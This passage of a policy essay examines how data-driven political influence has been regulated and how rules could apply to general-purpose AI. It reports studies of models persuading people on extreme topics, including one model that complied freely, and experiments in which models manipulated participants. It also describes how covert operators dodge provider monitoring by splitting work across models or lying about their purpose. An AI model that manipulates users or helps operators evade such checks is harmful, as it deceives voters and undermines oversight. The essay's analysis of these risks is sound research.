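Nix's penalty related more directly to the services SCL sold. The Next Web's *Honey traps and bribery* (2020) reported that the Insolvency Service, which pursues directors of failed companies for misconduct, had acted on a referral from the ICO and found that he had let SCL offer clients bribery stings, honey traps and "voter disengagement campaigns". Nix did not dispute that he had caused or permitted the companies to market "potentially unethical services", according to LBC's *Ex-Cambridge Analytica boss banned from being a company director*. He accepted a seven-year ban, ending in October 2027, on running British limited companies.

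The ban addresses the fourth and fifth steps, the choice and delivery of messages, only by removing one man from company boards after the event. It did not apply to his colleagues, some of whom had already set up successor firms.

### The Federal Trade Commission's order

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened its investigation of Facebook in March 2018, when newspapers reported on Cambridge Analytica. Facebook was already under a 2012 order that forbade it to mislead users about privacy. The FTC alleged that Facebook had broken this order by sharing people's data with apps their friends had installed, even when they had chosen the strictest privacy settings. The FTC said some apps were still getting friends' data in June 2018, four years after Facebook had promised to stop sharing it.

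Facebook settled in July 2019 for $5 billion, about a month's revenue, and accepted a new 20-year order. App developers must certify that they follow Facebook's rules and justify their need for specific data, or lose access. Facebook must review the privacy risks of every new product, and Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, must certify each quarter that the company is complying. A false certificate can bring criminal penalties. Nix and Aleksandr Kogan, who had collected the data, separately agreed to restrictions on their future business.

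In *Prepared Remarks of Chairman Joe Simons*, the FTC's chairman, Simons (2019), called the settlement "groundbreaking", but two of the five commissioners voted against it. One of them, Chopra (2019), objected in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* that Facebook could still decide for itself how much data to collect, "as long as it creates a paper trail". The settlement also protected Facebook's executives from liability. Chopra cited internal documents showing that Facebook had let apps collect excessive data if they spent enough on its advertising, and had cut off apps that spent less.

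The 2012 order also required an outside assessor, and PricewaterhouseCoopers was doing that job while the violations took place. The new order bars the assessor from relying mainly on what Facebook's managers say and lets the FTC remove the assessor. These changes address part of Chopra's criticism, but not the part about how Facebook makes money.

### Europe's rules on political advertising

The European Union went further in a regulation that has applied since 10 October 2025. The European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising* cites the growth of online political advertising, advanced targeting and the threat of information manipulation as reasons for the rules. Political advertisements must carry a label and details of who paid, how much, and which audience the sponsor targeted. If an AI system helped choose that audience, viewers must be able to find that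 out too.

The strictest part covers online advertisements that use personal data to target people. Whoever controls the data must have collected it directly from the person, who must have explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. Even with consent, nobody may profile people using data on sensitive matters such as ethnic origin or political opinions.

A candidate for mayor who wants to reach young renters can't target online ads with a broker's list, because she did not get the data from the renters themselves. She can target by age and city if people gave those facts to the platform and agreed to this use. If someone refuses, the platform must offer them an equivalent service without political advertising. The rules govern the third and fifth steps, sorting people and delivering messages, and indirectly the first. She can still use a broker's list for leaflets, since the targeting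 rules apply only online.

Breaking the labelling rules can lead to fines of up to 6% of annual income or worldwide turnover, and breaking the targeting rules can lead to fines under general data protection law. According to EUbusiness, firms may not sell political advertising to sponsors from outside the EU in the three months before a vote.

Google and Meta chose to stop carrying political advertisements in the EU, although the law did not require it. Kroeber-Riel (2024) announced Google's withdrawal in *An update on political advertising in the European Union*, eleven months before the rules applied. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), Meta blamed "unworkable requirements" and legal uncertainty. Its ban, which also covers advertisements about social issues, took effect on 6 October 2025. *Meta and Google’s Ad Ban Upends Political Campaigning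 in Europe*, by Who Targets Me, a group that tracks political advertising, suggests that Meta cannot guarantee its targeting system uses no sensitive data and does not want to ask a few hundred million Europeans for permission.

### What the withdrawal cost

Researchers lost data straight away when Google deleted seven years of records of European political advertisements, according to AlgoSoc's *What data reveals about Meta and Google’s political ad ban* (2025). The regulation should eventually provide better data, because it gives researchers, journalists and election observers a right to ask for details of each campaign and sets up a public European archive. But the Commission launched only a pilot version of the archive in October 2026, a year after the platforms left.

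Until the archive works, outsiders depend on what advertisers report about themselves. Only 43 of the 65 campaigns that AlgoSoc checked in the Dutch election of October 2025 reported which media they had used. D66, the biggest spender, did not report this for its €2.4 million campaign.

The withdrawal also removed a cheap way for small parties and local candidates to find their voters. A pensioners' party can waste most of its television budget on young viewers, but it could limit its Facebook advertisements to older people. This simple targeting was much more common than the detailed targeting regulators feared. In 113 elections around the world, the median campaign spent 7.06% of its budget on advertisements with three or more targeting criteria. Most targeting used a single criterion, usually location.

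Some parties lost much more advertising than others. In Germany, Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* reports that about €14 million was spent on online political advertisements in the three months before the 2025 federal election. The far-right AfD spent 2.75% of this, less than €400,000, and the Greens spent about ten times as much. The group thinks the loss of advertising probably helped to shape the AfD's result in the 2026 election in the state of Saxony-Anhalt, but did not decide it. This may still overstate the effect, because political advertising usually changes few votes and there was no similar state where the advertisements continued to compare with Saxony-Anhalt.

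In Hungary the withdrawal mainly hurt Fidesz, then the governing party. Bodies and people linked to the government had paid for 87% of the €10.6 million spent on Google and Meta advertisements in the first nine months of 2025, according to EDMO's *The Houdini ads*. Fidesz lost power in April 2026 after 16 years. UTS (2026) reports that journalists at the Hungarian fact-checking site Lakmusz argue that the withdrawal did more good than harm by disrupting the party's propaganda, although deepfakes and Russian-backed messages were still widespread on the platforms.

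Meta's ban also missed some political advertisements. SeeCheck's *The Consequences of Meta’s Political Ad Ban* cites an analysis of 181 political advertisements that 14 Fidesz candidates placed on Facebook in January 2026. Meta classified 19 as political and removed them. The other 162, which avoided explicit party branding, ran without a political label, so voters had less information about them than before the ban.

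### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence adopted in 2024, forbids AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. This ban has applied since February 2025, and violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that wins someone's vote with false claims might meet the first two conditions. It is much less clear that the voter has suffered significant harm, and damage to an election is hard to trace to any one conversation.

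The other provision classes AI systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk. Their makers may sell them, but must assess the risks, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and register the system in an EU database. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover. These requirements were to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027.

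The Act exempts tools whose output voters never see, such as software that organises a campaign. It plainly covers a chatbot that argues with voters, but may well not cover a program that ranks voters for volunteers to phone, although the ranking determines who hears from the campaign. The Act therefore mainly governs the choice and delivery of messages, and has few rules on sorting people. It also excludes systems used solely for military or national security purposes.

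### What each measure would have stopped

The table supposes that each measure had been in force, within its own territory, before the firm began its work.

| Measure | Cambridge Analytica | Crimson Hexagon's government sales | GoLaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform bans on surveillance tools | No, it profiled voters for advertising | No, Facebook investigated and restored access | Only if it relied on the platforms' own data feeds |
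| British data protection fines | No, the same law already applied in 2014 | No, the posts were public and the platforms had agreed | No, out of reach |
| Nix's ban as a director | Unlikely, colleagues could have run the firm | No | No |
| FTC order of 2019 | Probably, if Facebook had checked why Kogan's app wanted friends' data | No, its use of the data passed Facebook's review | No |
| EU political advertising rules | Yes for its online targeting, no for canvassing | No, it sold analysis | Unlikely, a hidden sender won't label its posts |
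| Withdrawal by Meta and Google | Yes for its Facebook advertisements | No | No, fake accounts post for free |
| AI Act | Unlikely, its models may fall under the exemption | No | No, it worked mainly in Asia |

The FTC row is marked "probably" because the outcome depends on enforcement. Facebook was already under the 2012 order when Kogan's app collected the data, and it left the app running even after refusing Kogan longer access. Every measure that might have stopped Cambridge Analytica would have done so by restricting its data or its advertisements, but GoLaxy needed neither a data feed nor an advertising account. Nothing in the table would have stopped a government from buying Crimson Hexagon's totals and then blocking a website.

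### Was the scandal a distraction?

Thirteen days after the date of the ICO's closing letter, Jennifer Cobbe (2020) argued in *Behind Cambridge Analytica lay a bigger threat to our democracy* that Cambridge Analytica had drawn attention away from Facebook. The firm had played only a small part in Donald Trump's campaign, she wrote, and its methods were commonplace and open to anyone through the tools that Facebook sells to every advertiser. Facebook makes money by analysing what users do and letting advertisers target them, so in Cobbe's view stopping one bad customer does not remove the cause. She wanted a ban on advertising based on people's behaviour, heavy regulation of the algorithms that recommend posts, and action against the platforms' power. Chopra had made a similar point the year before, calling Cambridge Analytica's scheme a "small-scale reflection" of Facebook's own tactics.

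The main problem with calling the Cambridge Analytica scandal a "distraction" is that it brought regulators to Facebook. It prompted the FTC's investigation, and the ICO's inquiry spread from one consultancy to platforms, data brokers and all the main British parties. Cobbe could reply, with Chopra, that the $5 billion settlement left Facebook's business model alone. That is true, but it happened because three commissioners were willing to accept those terms, not because the scandal had drawn their attention away from Facebook.

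Cobbe also wrote that there were "seemingly no significant breaches of the law" by Cambridge Analytica. The ICO had used a similar phrase, but about the campaign organisations on both sides of the referendum. SCL itself had pleaded guilty to a criminal offence.

The strongest objection to a ban on behavioural advertising is that some of SCL's work had nothing to do with Facebook. SCL filmed a politician taking a bribe in St Kitts and taught soldiers how to influence a population, and neither required behavioural advertising. Three days before Cobbe wrote, Emma Briant used an article for OCCRP to ask governments to stop hiring companies spun off from firms under investigation, and to call for oversight of the whole influence trade. A ban on behavioural advertising would do neither, but Briant's proposals would not change how Facebook makes money.

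Since October 2025, Europe's two largest platforms have officially stopped carrying targeted political advertising, which is a small part of what Cobbe proposed. She would dislike how it was done. When Facebook suspended political advertising in the United States in 2020, she objected that private companies "shouldn't be left to regulate our political processes". The platforms also still use recommendation algorithms. In the Netherlands, two far-right members of parliament secretly ran a Facebook page of AI-generated racist images and attacks on politicians. AlgoSoc found that it drew more engagement than any other political page on Facebook. The two deleted the page after journalists exposed them as its owners.

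## What the history implies for governing general-purpose AI

British and American regulators fined Facebook two to three years after the 2016 American election, and the European Union's limits on targeted political advertising took effect only in 2025. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at the University of Aston in England, gave a general reason for such delays in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but people can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma.

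Facebook's handling of data about users' friends illustrates the dilemma. When Facebook ended apps' access to that data in 2014, it gave existing apps another year because they depended on it, and this gave Aleksandr Kogan time to collect his data. But the dilemma does not always hold. Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertisements in the European Union within about a year of announcing that they would, though this harmed small parties and researchers.

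People already know that general-purpose AI is used in influence operations, since OpenAI and Anthropic regularly catch operators using their models. They know much less about how much the models add to what operators could do before. A mistaken rule about the use of a chatbot is much easier to correct than a mistaken decision to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A company can change the rules overnight for a model that runs on its own computers, but once it publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy and the company can't take it back.

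### Function creep without an original function

In *The concept of function creep*, the Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops (2021) defined function creep as a change in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. This is narrower than a system gradually coming to do more than its makers built it for, which people often accept. Few complained of creep, for example, when phones gained cameras.

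A system's proper activity is whatever people accept the system as being for. The change is imperceptible because each step looks like more of the same, and transformative because the result is different in kind. People who accepted the old activity then have grounds to dispute the new one. Crimson Hexagon sold much the same service to a brewer and to a Russian nonprofit with ties to the Kremlin, and each contract looked like one more customer. But a brewer can respond to complaints by changing its beer, while a government can respond by blocking the website where they appear. For Koops, calling something function creep means arguing that an apparently gradual change has become a change in kind and should be debated.

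In a published reply, the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, treats function creep as the normal way algorithmic systems work. On this view, the ability to take on new functions is a core feature of these systems, so people should expect others to repurpose them, sometimes in ways that infringe rights.

General-purpose models have even less of a fixed purpose than Crimson Hexagon's software did. Companies advertise them as able to do almost anything with text, and their design accommodates translating propaganda as readily as translating a hotel brochure. If no purpose was set at the start, nobody can identify when a model was diverted from it. The EU's AI Act has a similar difficulty, because its category for election systems depends on a system's intended use.

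Koops's test still works for the products and data around the model. A customer-service tool built on a language model has a purpose, and so does a survey answer or a list of newspaper subscribers. Rules based on purpose therefore make more sense for products and data than for the models themselves.

General-purpose models also make it harder to see when a monitoring firm starts posting. Such a firm used to need commenting software and people who could write convincingly, and it usually advertised the new service. An outsider might notice any of these. Now a firm that uses a language model to summarise complaints can have it write fake replies the same day. Outsiders see nothing new, but the company that runs the model may see both requests.

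Nobody can monitor how people use models they download. The machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best closed models on the market. For influence work, even a much longer delay might not matter. In the large British study of chatbot persuasion, a model small enough to run on a laptop was as persuasive as a much larger commercial one when a second model chose its replies, and the success of Rybar's tweets depended mostly on which account posted them.

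### Limits on use

OpenAI restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying. Its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, says the company also prohibits the use of its products to manipulate political views. The document concedes that OpenAI's production models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

The best argument for leaving enforcement to the provider is that a provider can act quickly and across borders. No American court was likely to stop a private Chinese company from posing as Americans worried about electricity bills. OpenAI could close the accounts as soon as it noticed them, and it had to show only a breach of its terms, not a crime.

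But an operator can try another model. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recent models would try to persuade people on harmful topics such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never did. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, without any tricks to get around its safeguards. Such requests are also the easiest to recognise as harmful. A model that refuses to recruit terrorists may still write forty comments about electricity bills, because nothing in a single comment shows that the operator is posing as forty people.

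A ban on using AI for campaigning would mostly affect people who obey it. A candidate for a town council who has no staff might use a chatbot to draft an honest leaflet. She would lose that help, while a covert operator could still get it by lying about what the text is for. A rule against concealment would be fairer. It would cover requests to invent local residents who endorse a policy, or to keep a platform from noticing that several accounts are run by the same people. Companies would make mistakes in applying this rule too, because novelists invent residents and advertising agencies write in many voices.

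To enforce either rule, a company has to search its users' conversations for political activity. It is then running an opinion-monitoring system, on text that is often more private than the public posts Crimson Hexagon collected, and a government could ask for the results. Safeguards can also drift from their original purpose. A company can reduce this risk by looking for signs of coordination, such as one person running 29 accounts, and ignoring which political side the text supports.

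### Checks on customers

Banks have to verify a customer's identity before opening an account. AI companies could do the same for customers who buy automated access in large volumes. They could look most closely at customers who combine opinion monitoring with mass posting, because many honest firms do one or the other but far fewer do both.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a provider has a million business customers, of which 20,000 use its models to analyse social media posts, 10,000 use them to publish in bulk, and 600 do both. If each review takes two hours, checking the 600 would take one person about 30 weeks, while checking all one million would take a thousand people about a year. The reviewer would mainly need to know which accounts the customer will post from and whether those accounts name the client. An airline that answers complaints under its own name could pass in minutes.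 Archimedes would have had to lie to pass, and a documented lie gives the provider clear grounds to ban a customer and useful information to share with other providers.

Operators can avoid this check by splitting the work. OpenAI wrote when introducing its February 2026 report on misuse that operators may use different AI models at different stages and seldom keep to one platform. A firm could buy its monitoring from one company and its writing from another, and neither would see both. Providers would have to share information, as OpenAI did when it tipped off Anthropic about the Kenyan marketer. The check could also hurt people with good reasons to hide their names, such as exiles who publish news about a dictatorship and fear for relatives at home. A provider could exempt small accounts, but then a patient operator could open many of them.

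### Thresholds for persuasion

Some AI companies publish safety frameworks, in which they name dangerous abilities, test new models for them and promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level. OpenAI and Google have moved in opposite directions on persuasion:

| Date | Company | Treatment of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI | One of four risks that it tracked, on a scale from low to critical |
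| April 2025 | OpenAI | Removed from its Preparedness Framework |
| September 2025 | Google | A new threshold for "harmful manipulation" |
| April 2026 | Google | The threshold stays, with the label "exploratory" |
| May 2026 | OpenAI | Listed as a risk in a separate document for regulators, without levels |

OpenAI originally tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI announced that it would instead handle persuasion through the Model Spec, its limits on political use, and investigations of misuse. It now tracks an ability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It did not explain in the announcement which of these tests persuasion fails.

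The risk is plausible, since operators already use the models. It is also measurable, because researchers have tested chatbots on tens of thousands of people with control groups, which nobody can do with biological weapons. It is harder to call the risk severe, because most exposed operations reached few people. Whether it is new depends on the use. Archimedes ran fake accounts without language models, but no firm could argue knowledgeably with a hundred thousand people at once without them. Most changes of opinion fade within months, though the winner of an election stays in office for years. The case for tracking persuasion is therefore stronger for a chatbot that argues with voters than for a model that writes posts for fake accounts.

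The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected at the time in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He had considered persuasion one of the best parts of the first version, and complained that OpenAI had not even kept it as a "research category", meaning an ability that needs more study. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its usage rules. He added that AI's persuasive power in politics was "still a contested issue".

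Whether a company tracks an ability makes a practical difference. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 after its Astra model came close to the critical level for cyberattacks. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. The 2025 version of the framework set no level for persuasion, so no finding about persuasion could have triggered a similar response.

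OpenAI returned to persuasion in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which it wrote to meet Californian and European requirements. The framework covers "harmful manipulation", including influence operations and election interference. OpenAI sets three levels of ability each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over a model, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach exploratory and believes that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than tests beforehand. The framework's examples of severe harm are more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage or losses from a single incident, but the harm from a manipulated election is hard to measure in deaths or dollars. OpenAI still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

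OpenAI is right about fake accounts, because a test before release can measure how persuasive a model's text is, but not whether an operator has an account with 600,000 followers. Monitoring after release is less suited to chatbots that argue with people directly, because their persuasiveness comes from the model, and a company can measure it before release.

Google DeepMind (2025) set a threshold for that second use. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" through its interactions with people in high-stakes settings, making severe harm more likely. Readers of a fake account's posts do not interact with the model, so a model could stay below Google's threshold and still write everything a troll farm publishes.

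### What Google tested

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies that Google DeepMind ran with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers recorded each participant's attitude, then randomly assigned people to material that involved no AI, a model explicitly instructed to manipulate them, or a model that steered them without such instructions. Afterwards they measured attitudes again, observed what people did in tasks such as a simulated investment, and told them what the study had been about.

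The researchers measured how often the model used manipulative tactics as well as whether it changed minds. The model used these tactics most when the researchers told it to. It was least effective on health, where they tracked which dietary supplements people preferred, and success in one subject did not predict success in another. A company that wants to know whether its model can manipulate voters therefore has to test it on politics, and probably in more than one country. King notes that behaviour in the laboratory may not predict behaviour outside it.

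Google distinguishes manipulation, which exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses, from rational persuasion with facts and evidence. The distinction leaves out concealment. The Chinese campaign against American data centres included links to genuine news stories about power prices, so some of its comments might count as rational persuasion under this definition. They were still deceptive, because the people supposedly writing them did not exist.

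According to its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google assessed its newest model for harmful manipulation in October 2026, with independent outside testing. The report's sections on how well the safeguards hold up cover cyberattacks and weapons, not manipulation.

Both companies also take competitors' lower standards into account. Google may conclude that releasing a model adds little risk if another public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promises to announce this and to check that overall risk does not rise meaningfully. Each decision could be sensible alone, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard. Google acknowledges that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless the whole industry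 adopts them.

A law could require the same persuasion tests of every large developer, but it would still leave out small models, and a small model was persuasive enough in the British study.

### Limits on reusing personal data

The rule with the clearest link to past abuse is a ban on reusing personal data for political persuasion without the person's consent. Kogan's survey-takers and their friends did not expect their Facebook data to go to a political consultancy. Europe already has such a rule for online political advertising. Legislators could extend it to chatbots, which collect a good deal of information about people's politics from what they type, and to companies that use credit card histories to simulate voters.

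However, this would probably do little to protect elections. Personal data added very little to a chatbot's persuasiveness in the British study, and a network of fake accounts doesn't need any.

GoLaxy held about 23 million Taiwanese household records, and the operators that Anthropic linked to an Iranian exile group had compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran. Someone can use files like these to blackmail or harass people even if the influence operation changes no votes. The AI Now Institute's essay cites the legal scholar Paul Bernal's view that the risk of function creep exists whenever anyone holds data. If that is right, a duty to delete data protects people better than a promise about how a company will use it. But neither offers much protection against a foreign government, which can ignore both.

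### Disclosure by buyers

Most proposals focus on the companies that make or sell the tools. But banning one seller does little while its customers still want the service. Ohlberg describes GoLaxy as one example of a large for-profit industry, and within months of SCL's collapse, its former staff were selling training to NATO armies.

Buyers are often easier to find than sellers because they include ministries, parties and companies with offices, budgets and auditors. Tal Hanan's group, a seller, did not even have a public name. A law could require every public body, party and large company to publish its contracts for opinion monitoring and for messages that other people deliver on its behalf. Such disclosures might reveal a lot. In China, ChinaFile learned about the Beijing court's plan for secret commenters from an ordinary procurement notice.

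A buyer who wants secrecy will hide the contract behind a consultancy or describe it as "market research", and a foreign state won't file a declaration at all. Still, a missing declaration is much easier to prove in court than an effect on voters, because a prosecutor would need only the invoice and a register with no matching entry. An honest health ministry might find that publishing a contract to track vaccine rumours feeds the rumours, but it would look worse if a newspaper found the contract first.

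### Access for outside evaluators

The companies that report influence operations choose which cases to publish and rate those cases themselves. The newsletter frontierrisk makes a similar criticism in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, arguing that Google's framework relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. The organisations work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises under rules on conflicts of interest and publication. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

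An evaluator with access to monitoring could estimate how common influence operations are, which is not possible from the published cases. Suppose a provider has ten million active accounts and the evaluator examines 10,000 at random. If three belong to covert operations, the best estimate for the whole service is 3,000, with a wide margin of roughly 600 to 9,000. If the provider had caught only 50 such accounts, it would be missing most of them even at the low end of that range. A second sample a year later could show whether the problem was growing.

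This would intrude on privacy, since someone would have to read conversations by thousands of people who had done nothing wrong. Evaluators could begin with patterns of activity, such as how many accounts share a payment card, and read conversations only where those patterns look suspicious. They would miss some operations that way, so the estimate would be too low.

Governments are also starting to get early access. An American executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine leading models up to 30 days before release. According to The Information, the Trump administration was refusing in early November to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether it covers influence operations. A government would also have a conflict of interest in judging this subject, because governments have been among the main customers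 for influence since Simulmatics went to Saigon.

### The case for doing less

Sceptics can point out that people who expose influence operations use the same methods as the operators. They collect posts in bulk, group accounts by behaviour and track how stories spread. Brett Goldstein identified the GoLaxy papers by pasting them into a language model. A strict ban on collecting posts in bulk would probably stop these researchers before it stopped GoLaxy, because researchers obey platforms' terms of service. The same tools also let a food company find out that people are falling ill, a health agency learn which rumour is keeping parents from vaccinating their children, and a campaign hear from voters its canvassers never meet.

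They can also point to a long record of exaggeration. James Vicary's popcorn figures were worthless, a magazine compared the People Machine to the atomic bomb, and Cambridge Analytica advertised more data than it had. Such claims helped salesmen win customers and critics win readers. Laws based on the marketing would have spent sixty years banning tools that barely worked.

This argument is strong against fears about targeting but weaker against fears about chatbots, because the evidence that chatbots persuade people comes from randomised experiments, many of them by academics with no product to sell. Few voters may ever choose to argue with a political chatbot, though, and Ohlberg's advice that the Chinese firms' impact should be "neither exaggerated nor underestimated" applies to chatbots too.

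A persuasion threshold is worth imposing only if models can change many minds in real conditions, but the case for a duty to disclose contracts does not depend on that. If a city police department pays a company to post comments praising it under invented names, the city's residents are entitled to know, even if nobody believed the comments.
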